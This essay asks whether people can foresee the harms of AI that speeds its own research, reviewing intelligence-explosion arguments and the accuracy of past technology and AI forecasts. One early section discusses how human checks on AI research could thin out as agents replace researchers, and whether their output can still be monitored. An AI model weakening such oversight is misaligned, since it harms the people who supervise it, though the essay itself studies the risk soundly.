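# Can People Foresee the Harms of Fast-Moving AI? Forecasting Records, Historical Comparisons and Human Restraint in Research

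## What does the argument claim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. In 2023 the best systems could handle only those AI research tasks that take a human expert seconds; by September 2026 they were completing tasks that take experts hours or days. The comparison comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

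Some researchers, including several at those companies, doubt that people can foresee the harms of a technology that moves this fast. The strongest version of their argument has three parts. AI may gain dangerous abilities faster than people can work out what will go wrong. Earlier technologies cannot show how much time people will have to do this, because none of them did the research that improved it. And the scientists who might once have hesitated over dangerous work, refused to do it or warned the public may not be involved in the research. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can improve on published AI research, includes a short version of the argument among its caveats: such agents could speed up discovery at "a pace that outstrips our ability to assess their implications".

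The argument claims that people cannot count on anticipation, which means identifying a harm, its likely form and its rough timing early enough to act on it. It does not claim that disaster is certain. A harm is different from a capability, which is what an AI system can do, as shown by tests or use, whether or not anyone has yet used it for good or ill. For example, a model may be capable of finding an unknown flaw in a hospital's software, but for this to cause a harm, such as staff being unable to open patient records, someone has to get hold of the model, want to attack and beat the defences.

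### Four premises

The argument breaks into four premises, and each supports a different conclusion.

1. AI capabilities grow very fast.
2. AI helps to build AI, so the pace may itself rise.
3. Forecasts and analogies from earlier technologies therefore mislead.
4. The people who once slowed dangerous research may drop out of the process.

Fast growth by itself supports the conclusion that safeguards may come too late. Researchers often measure this growth by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the most advanced model of its time a horizon of 70 minutes of an expert coder's work, at the stricter rate of 80%. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being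 outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. She may well be right, but a system can find software flaws without matching people at everything.

Foresight depends on how the growth compares with response time, the time from the first sign of a capability to a working safeguard against its harms. Suppose a safeguard takes eighteen months. If serious misuse follows the first sign by three years, the safeguard is ready eighteen months early. If misuse follows within a year, the safeguard is at least six months late. This can happen without the pace increasing, if it is already fast.

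The next premise concerns a rising pace of AI development. Automation of AI research means that AI systems design, build and test new AI systems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues divide this work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. They count as automation everything from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do all of the work. Some of the work is already automated. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, showing that the share of its approved code written by AI systems rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But code is only part of the work, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) acknowledges that AI cannot yet design its own successor unaided and may never do so.

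The feared end point is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress until years of advances take months or less. Growth models address whether the loop would get that far or fade as new ideas become harder to find. Its effect on foresight is easier to see. If misuse in the example above follows the first sign by a year for one generation of systems, six months for the next and three months for the one after, the eighteen-month safeguard arrives six, twelve and then fifteen months late. Planners who expect each interval to be as long as the last will overestimate the time they have.

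That is the main reason for saying that history misleads. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one being forecast. A forecaster who looks at how long governments took to make cars and aircraft safe, and expects something similar for AI, is taking the outside view, which means judging by similar past cases. One who starts from the particulars of AI, such as what systems can do now, who has them and how fast they improve, is taking the inside view. The outside view protects against the common error of thinking one's own case special, but the forecaster still has to choose the reference class. According to the argument, if AI can build better AI, cars and aircraft do not belong in that class, because they cannot design better versions of themselves.

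Chan, Winter and colleagues grant that earlier technologies had feedback loops too, such as better computer chips running the tools used to design even better chips. They think AI differs in how much of the work it would take over. As AI systems replace people on a growing share of research tasks, each software improvement speeds up a larger share of the research. This is a difference of degree, and it becomes large only if AI automates much of the work.

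The premise about people concerns human restraint, the ways in which researchers delay, refuse, expose or stop research. For most of AI's history, people carried out every step of development, so somebody could refuse to go on at any step. Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out that if companies come to need far fewer researchers, decisions about dangerous capabilities could fall to a handful of people with few checks on them. Those who remain may also no longer know the systems well enough to notice errors. So fewer people will be in a position to foresee a harm, and a harm that somebody does foresee may go ahead anyway.

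### What survives if the loop fails

The premises about speed and about people do not depend on whether an intelligence explosion is possible, which is the focus of much of the public debate.

The argument from speed is older than the modern idea of the loop. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, made it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He described a program that learned to play checkers and could beat the man who wrote it after 10 to 20 hours of playing and instruction. If people take longer to understand a machine than the machine takes to act, they may learn what went wrong only afterwards, like a driver who reacts too slowly and hits the wall. No machine in his account designs another machine. Wiener also gave a separate reason to distrust precedent. Earlier machines involved only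 power, while the new ones involved a degree of thinking, so assumptions from a generation before no longer held. The claim that history misleads therefore keeps some of its support without the loop, though it loses most of it.

If a laboratory replaced nine in ten of its researchers with AI agents that worked no faster and no better, progress would continue at its old rate, but only a tenth as many people could object. Faster agents would make this worse. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 agents, a number chosen for illustration, would produce about a trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, while a thousand people reading full time get through roughly 100 million words, about a ten-thousandth as much. People could not read everything the agents wrote, but they might still be able to supervise them, since a reviewer who samples well may catch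 a great deal. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that AI agents leave extensive logs and that a company can watch them continuously in a way that human staff would not accept. Automated research might therefore be easier to inspect than human research, but that would not mean that anyone inside the laboratory would refuse an order.

### Good, Vinge and the limit of prediction

The loop first appeared in the literature five years after Wiener's article, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). I. J. Good, a British mathematician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind.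 He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He put the odds of one being built in the twentieth century at better than even, but none was. He made little attempt to predict how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) observes that Good takes for granted that the design step can repeat, with each machine building a better one. Ord uses the broader term recursive self-improvement, which covers loops that explode, loops that only speed progress up by some multiple and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out.

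Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, developed Good's passing remark into a thesis. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity, a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He reasoned from the speed of trial and error. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while humans can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a machine that ran such simulations faster still would leave the human past as far behind as humans had left the animals. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had run into this limit early, as an "opaque wall across the future". He expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers who caused it.

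Two features of the paper are in tension with the thesis. Vinge himself used the rise of humankind as a reference class, though he conceded that he could offer only analogies. He also forecast, based on the steady improvement of computer hardware, that superhuman intelligence would come within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He noted the writer Charles Platt's objection that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge thought people could predict the arrival of the machines but nothing after it.

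### Four things to forecast

The question "can people foresee what AI will do?" combines at least four questions: whether people can forecast its capabilities, its diffusion (the spread of the technology into actual use by firms, governments and the public), its harms, and the response to those harms. AI that finds software flaws shows how different these questions are.

| Object of the forecast | Question in the example | What past cases offer |
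|---|---|---|
| Capability | When will a model find flaws that human experts miss? | Trends within AI; little from other technologies if AI speeds up its own development |
| Diffusion | How soon will attackers and defenders use it? | A good deal, so long as organisations take up new tools at a human pace |
| Harm | What sort of attack, on whom, and when? | The familiar kinds of harm; less often the exact form or date |
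| Response | How long until engineers patch the flaws and legislators change the rules? | A good deal, so long as people do the responding |

The last row is a problem for anyone who would reject precedent altogether. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that understanding a new technology and responding to it already takes years, and that institutions may not speed up when AI does. That judgement rests on past cases, so people who make the argument rely on precedent to predict how institutions will respond while rejecting it as a guide to AI capability. This is consistent, but they need to explain why AI would break past patterns in capability and not in response.

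Chan, Winter and colleagues give a reason that applies better in some fields than in others. In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital, and AI could speed up both at once. In biology, AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people must manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. Past vaccination campaigns remain a fair guide to producing and delivering vaccines, even if nothing in history is a guide to AI-assisted design.

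Harm poses a separate problem for forecasters, because people usually learn what a technology does wrong from its milder failures. Ord argues that larger jumps in capability from one model to the next would remove the chance to learn from systems of middling power. A related problem, the Collingridge dilemma, is that a technology's effects are hardest to predict while it is still easy to change. Secrecy could also remove some of the early evidence. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 expected companies or governments increasingly to keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Outsiders would then have to base their forecasts on older models.

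### Who holds the argument and who disputes it

The argument's most prominent supporters today include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. All four signed the September 2026 article with Chan and Winter. The argument's best-known opponents are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that AI is a normal technology whose effects will arrive as fast as organisations learn to use it.

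The signatories make a weaker claim than the strongest form of the argument. They allow that AI systems might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they become superhuman in general, which would give society more time. They also accept that even superhuman systems would be delayed by experiments, specialised materials and regulators, but they still think the stakes are high enough to require preparation in advance.

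It is hard to tell how widely other researchers share the worry. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people, and 20 of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the team had invited 182 people, found seven of its participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and reached ten more through referrals and professional contacts. People who already took the idea seriously, whether they defended or attacked it, were therefore more likely to end up in the sample. In the sample, academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at the leading AI companies did. The company researchers see the newest systems first, but they also work for firms whose plans assume that the automation will succeed.

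## How accurate have forecasts of past technologies been?

If people forecast ordinary technologies badly, there is reason to worry about their foresight on AI even if AI is not unusual. Researchers who have checked old forecasts against events report success rates from 3% to 76%. Forecasters differ in skill, and some technologies are easier to predict than others, but much of the variation comes from how the researchers graded vague claims, near misses and missed dates.

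The best-known list of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000* (1967), in which Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts from industry and universities grade each one independently. The five grades ran from a remarkable prediction that had come true down to "What were they thinking?" Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average fell in the top two grades, and about 45 of the 100 did. The panel gave its highest ratings to forecasts such as the pervasive use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and rated human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives near the bottom.

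About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than half in the other fields. Albright attributes this to the fact that anyone in 1967 could already see these technologies getting better and cheaper, and the trend lasted. The economist John Kay makes a similar point about the misses, arguing that anyone who in 1966 had projected the recent pace of change would have expected far too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics.

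Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 to come true. He points to a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, to which Kahn and Wiener gave odds equivalent to a probability between 17% and 83%. This implies that they put the main list above 83%. Muehlhauser allows that they may have meant something weaker by "great likelihood", but they were overconfident even on that reading.

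### When a late arrival counts as a miss

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a far better record. They took 81 statements from five 1990s sources that forecast the military technology of 2020, including a formal report for defence planners and a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, cyber and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, a gap in the same direction as the one Albright found.

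Kott and Perconti's test was generous, however. A forecast passed if by 2020 the technology existed anywhere in the developed world as a tested system, a product on sale or an experiment in the field. The technology could arrive fifteen years early, or never enter regular service, and the forecast would still get full marks. They had also removed statements too vague to grade.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) applied a stricter test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. As Kott and Perconti describe it, each forecast named a year and succeeded only if the event came within 30% of the forecast's horizon before or after that year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 passed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. By that test, 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those eleven or more years ahead did. The longer forecasts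 did worse even though they had more room for error, since a twenty-year forecast could miss by six years and still pass.

Some of the gap between 76% and 14% may come from the samples, because weapons take decades to develop and an officer writing in the 1990s could foresee many of them. The rest probably comes from the difference between the questions, since forecasters seem to be better at predicting what will exist than when. This is a serious weakness because anticipation requires at least rough timing. Planners can't correct for it by adding or subtracting a few years, because Fye and colleagues found that forecasts put events too early about as often as too late.

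Fye and colleagues looked at nine features of the forecasts, and only the time horizon and the forecasting method made a statistically significant difference. Carie Mullins, a member of the team, wrote a longer account of the work for the US Defense Department in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Mullins found that forecasts based on quantitative trends predicted timing better than those based on opinion. The comparison does not establish why, but part of the reason may be that analysts use trend methods mostly where a trend is already smooth and therefore easier to predict.

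### Futurists and their graders

The writer and engineer Dan Luu gave the harshest scores. To avoid cherry-picking, he took Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded their predictions as written. Ray Kurzweil, whose admirers claim that 86% of his predictions were right, got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3%, and Patrick Dixon scored highest with 10%. Luu could not grade several others because their predictions were too vague or concerned dates still far off.

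Luu then looked for people who had done better. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon and Google, got about half of his nine predictions right. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning 23 bets out of 23, mainly by betting against other people's wild claims. Luu chose these people from memory and admits that this could bias the result. He attributes the better records, apart from Caplan's, to deep knowledge of the subject.

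Many of the futurists whose predictions failed had assumed a feedback loop in technological progress. Kurzweil held that technology improves the tools that make technology, so growth accelerates. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years life expectancy would rise by more than a year every year, at a time when it was rising by about 0.2 years annually in the United States. Alvin Toffler had written in 1970 that "technology feeds on itself", and according to Luu he often picked trends that were about to stop. Both men applied the idea to almost everything, with little attention to how each technology worked. Their failures are a reason not to assume a feedback loop, though they do not show whether one exists in AI research.

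Holden Karnofsky judges past forecasts less harshly in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to know whether a poor record of prediction undermined that view. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whose fame did not depend on being right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, excluded their fiction, and paid contractors to grade the predictions it found. The figures below cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead.

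| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, third group left out | Share right, third group counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky uses the higher percentages. Luu objects that near misses should count as misses, and that Arb gave full marks to some statements that predicted nothing, such as that something "may well" happen. The last column is stricter than Luu's rule, which excludes ambiguous cases, but it lowers the scores by less than ten points. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) reports Arb's own verdict that the writers were neither great nor terrible.

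Luu and Karnofsky differ over what a forecast is for. Luu asks whether anyone should rely on a given prediction, and an accuracy rate of 45% is a poor basis for that. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people can make predictions that are far from obvious and still have a fair chance of being right. His standard is more useful for deciding which dangers deserve some preparation, since a 40% chance of a grave harm is ample reason to act. But this requires forecasters to state such a probability accurately, and Kahn and Wiener implied that theirs was above 83%.

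### Why the old records are hard to read

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, asked how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more, and concluded that he could learn little from the historical record. The most common problem is that the forecasts are vague. For example, in 1964 forecasters predicted a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991, but whether they were right depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

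Even a precise forecast can be impossible to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but when a later study looked for the true figure, its two sources disagreed and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Few forecasters stated how confident they were, so we can't tell whether someone who was right half the time recognized the uncertainty or was nearly sure of being right.

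Graders also lack a baseline. Anyone can build a good record by predicting the obvious, so a success rate means little unless the grader knows how well a casual guess would have done. The psychologist Philip Tetlock solved this for political forecasts by giving experts a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. He could then calculate how a random guesser would score. Technology forecasts rarely have a fixed set of answers.

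Muehlhauser adds that forecasters had little reason to be careful, since nobody involved in even the most prominent exercises seems to have checked the forecasts afterward. The studies can seldom isolate what made a forecast accurate, and their lessons may not apply to people who now train themselves to state probabilities well. He also complains that writers on both sides of the question argue from anecdotes, choosing a few successes or a few failures. Luu describes how futurists benefit from this, since someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to advertise.

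### Extrapolating from costs

A statistical forecaster can avoid most of these problems by predicting a number that somebody measures every year, such as the cost of a solar panel. Two rules are common. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a steady percentage each year, while under Wright's law they fall by a steady percentage each time total past production doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) reproduces a summary by Nagy and colleagues (2013), who compared such rules and found Wright's law the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. *Technological Parasitism* also reports their estimate that the square root of the error, on a logarithmic scale, grows linearly with how far ahead the forecast looks, so the error itself grows at an increasing rate. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested both rules on the same data and found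 that they nearly always missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so the choice between them matters less than one might expect.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) turned Moore's law into a model that also estimates the likely error of its forecasts, and tested it on 53 technologies. The model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it changes each year by a constant amount (the drift) plus a random shock. The shocks have lasting effects, so a year of unusually fast improvement leaves the cost lower from then on than it would otherwise have been. To make a forecast, the model starts from the logarithm of today's cost and adds the average past yearly change for each year ahead.

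Such a forecast goes wrong in two ways. New shocks pile up after the forecast date, and their variance grows in proportion to the number of years ahead. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from a limited number of past steps, and a small mistake in the yearly rate builds up with every year of projection. If the shocks are independent of one another, the two combine as follows:

variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

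Here K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ the number of years ahead, and m the number of past yearly steps in the data. The second term is larger than the first when τ is greater than m, so when forecasters look further ahead than their data reach back, uncertainty about the true trend adds more error than future shocks do. Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated. If good years tend to follow good years, the errors are larger than this formula gives.

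Suppose a component costs $100 today, the logarithm of its cost has fallen by 0.10 a year on average (roughly 10% a year), and K is also 0.10. The table gives the central forecast and the range that should contain the true cost about two-thirds of the time.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | Range with 20 past steps | Range with 5 past steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $61 | $47 to $78 | $44 to $83 |
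| 10 | $37 | $25 to $54 | $21 to $64 |
| 20 | $14 | $7 to $25 | $5 to $37 |

A short history makes a five-year forecast only slightly less precise. For a twenty-year forecast, someone with five steps of history can say only that the price will probably end up between a twentieth and just over a third of today's. The true range is wider, because five steps are also too few to estimate K accurately.

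Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from only the data available at a past date and comparing the result with what followed. When they used their formula to rescale the errors, the rescaled errors for many technologies and time horizons followed a common pattern. A forecaster can therefore know in advance roughly how wrong a forecast is likely to be, which Kahn and Wiener did not know about theirs.

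The method has limited use, though. It needs years of cost data, so it cannot be applied to a technology that does not yet exist, and long cost records tend to come from technologies that did well enough for people to keep collecting the data. It also assumes that the drift stays the same, an assumption rejected by people who expect AI to accelerate its own development. A cost curve also does not predict what people will do with the product. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrong to conclude that homes would have a great many of them by 2005.

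### From what technology does to what it causes

Dixon's mistake was about use, and forecasts of harm also depend on predicting use. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti graded whether or when technologies arrived, but not whether anyone had foreseen the damage they would do. Kott and Perconti also excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

Arb's graders separated predictions about what technology would be able to do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Subtracting the first group from Karnofsky's totals gives the score for the second. Asimov was right on 73% of the capability predictions that the graders could settle and on 32% of the others. Clarke's figures were 51% and 40%, and Heinlein's were 41% and 19%. The same graders marked all three, and each did worse on social effects than on capabilities. Asimov's and Heinlein's samples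 are small, though, and most social effects are not harms, so this is only an indirect test of how well people foresee harm. Businesses have misjudged the consequences of technology too. In *Lack of imagination can stifle progress*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg recalls that Western Union declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000.

Harms that nobody predicted are even harder to count, because grading a list of predictions doesn't reveal them. Luu gives the example of several futurists who foresaw factories and shops receiving goods just in time and praised the efficiency. None of them mentioned that such supply chains would be fragile, as many industries discovered between 2020 and 2022. Kott and Perconti acknowledge the same gap in their study and consider missing a technology as serious an error as making a false prediction.

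False alarms are easier to find. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". He was writing about population, not a technology, but his mistakes resemble those of the optimists, and when Luu looked briefly and informally at other well-known pessimists, he found them no more accurate. Vanston points out in *Better Forecasts* that the best forecasts often do not come true because decision-makers act to prevent what they predict, so a simple count of hits and misses would record both a heeded warning and a false alarm as misses. This does not excuse Ehrlich's forecast, because he wrote that nothing could prevent a large rise in the death rate.

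Forecasts of when technologies will arrive have been mediocre up to about ten years ahead and poor beyond that, at least when judged on their dates. Even Kurzweil's predictions follow this pattern. In gradings by volunteers that Karnofsky cites, Kurzweil's ten-year predictions split about evenly between true and false, while at twenty years false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. Luu thinks these gradings were too lenient and that the ten-year set received too little grading to be trusted. Extrapolating a measured trend has been the most accurate method, and it also gives an estimate of its own error. People who rely on unaided judgment are less accurate about dates and tend to be overconfident.

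Forecasters can seldom predict harms by extending a cost curve, so they usually have to rely on judgement, the weaker method. The best-designed tests of judgement come from politics, where outcomes, like the harms of a technology, depend on what people decide to do. Tetlock's experts did worse on questions three to five years ahead than on questions one or two years ahead, though Muehlhauser found the drop smaller than commonly believed. When Tetlock published those results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due.

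## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Most of the dates that early researchers gave for human-level AI were too early, while most people who have forecast AI test scores since 2021 have guessed too low. Forecasts of test scores are much easier to check because they give a specific test, score and date.

### Dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied the best-known collection of AI predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a group worried about advanced AI, had searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the year with a 50% probability if a forecaster gave one. If someone dated only a machine slightly below or above human level,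 he used that date uncorrected.

They then tested the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had no visible advantage over journalists and amateurs, or over forecasters whose predictions had already failed. The data did not support another joke, that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

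The clustering of predicted dates is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Armstrong and Sotala compared the patterns by eye and only 15 predictions had failed. A 2010 prediction that human-level AI was twenty years away may still prove right. The disagreement among experts is stronger evidence of poor forecasting. Their dates were often fifty years apart, so many of them must be badly wrong whatever happens.

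Armstrong and Sotala attribute the poor record to the task itself. People develop good judgement when they quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody forecasting human-level AI gets that feedback. They also argue that managers can estimate how long a known quantity of work will take, but nobody can predict when someone will come up with a missing idea. Many forecasters assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power, without showing that no new ideas were necessary.

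In a separate 2016 study, Muehlhauser went back to the original sources and found only one wave of optimism about human-level AI, from about 1956 to 1973. I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that an intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years. Some critics argue instead that AI has gone through repeated waves of hype, and that today's forecasts are therefore probably exaggerated too.

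But some of the most quoted examples are misleading. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, though in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, problem-solving and personal services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted another founder, Marvin Minsky, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser thinks the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated specialists' decisions on narrow tasks. The collection contains only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992.

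Muehlhauser also doubts that the collection is representative. About 70% of the individual forecasts came from the first AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who gathered the forecasts worked for an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded. So twenty-year forecasts may be typical of a few social circles and not of AI experts in general.

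The earliest survey Muehlhauser found avoids this problem. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI said when they expected machines with adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later. Roughly three in five chose a period that has now ended, but the most common answer, more than 50 years, is still consistent with events.

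*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI in the following decade. By every reasonable measure, the Dartmouth scientists should have been more reliable than an outsider like Dreyfus, so it would have been hard at the time to know whom to believe. But the scientists' predictions were wildly inaccurate, and Dreyfus was largely right about the limits of the methods they used.

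Current forecasts of when general AI will arrive cannot be checked yet, and they still differ by decades, partly because forecasters define the target differently. The Forecasting Research Institute polls a standing panel of AI experts, along with members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of past predictions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. To count as artificial general intelligence, a system must outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In July 2026, the combined forecast of users on the site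 Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system.

### Test scores rose faster than forecasters expected

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that his group had built, on which the best system then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and did not expect scores to pass 50% until 2025, but the actual figure in June 2022 was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from school to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Their forecasts had treated both results as very unlikely.

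Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, considered whether the forecasters had simply done a bad job. They had some excuses, since Google's record on MATH came out on the day the forecasts fell due and Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 for forecasts without that limit, and the 2022 MATH score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Steinhardt himself had thought the Hypermind forecasts too bold.

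Progress was slower than forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, the robustness test, which measured whether a system still recognises images that someone has altered to fool it. Anyone relying on these predictions would have expected AI systems to be worse at mathematics and harder to fool than they were.

Some forecasters seem to have learned from the surprise. Steinhardt registered his own predictions on two benchmarks for June 2023, and both results fell near the middle of his range. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranks him and the Metaculus crowd about equal, followed by AI experts, superforecasters and Hypermind, in that order. The ranking is rough because it rests on only two benchmarks, and because the experts and superforecasters had forecast only 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt compared their forecasts with Metaculus's newer one instead of the actual result.

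In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
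|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a third language-model benchmark | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Good forecasters sometimes give a low probability to something that happens, but all four misses here were in the same direction. The participants expected too much of green technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts.

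The institute's standing panel has since repeated the mistake with AI. In late 2025 it forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. Because each problem is worth nearly seven points, the forecast was too low by less than it appears.

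*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The median forecast can therefore be wrong even when a minority of experts were close to right.

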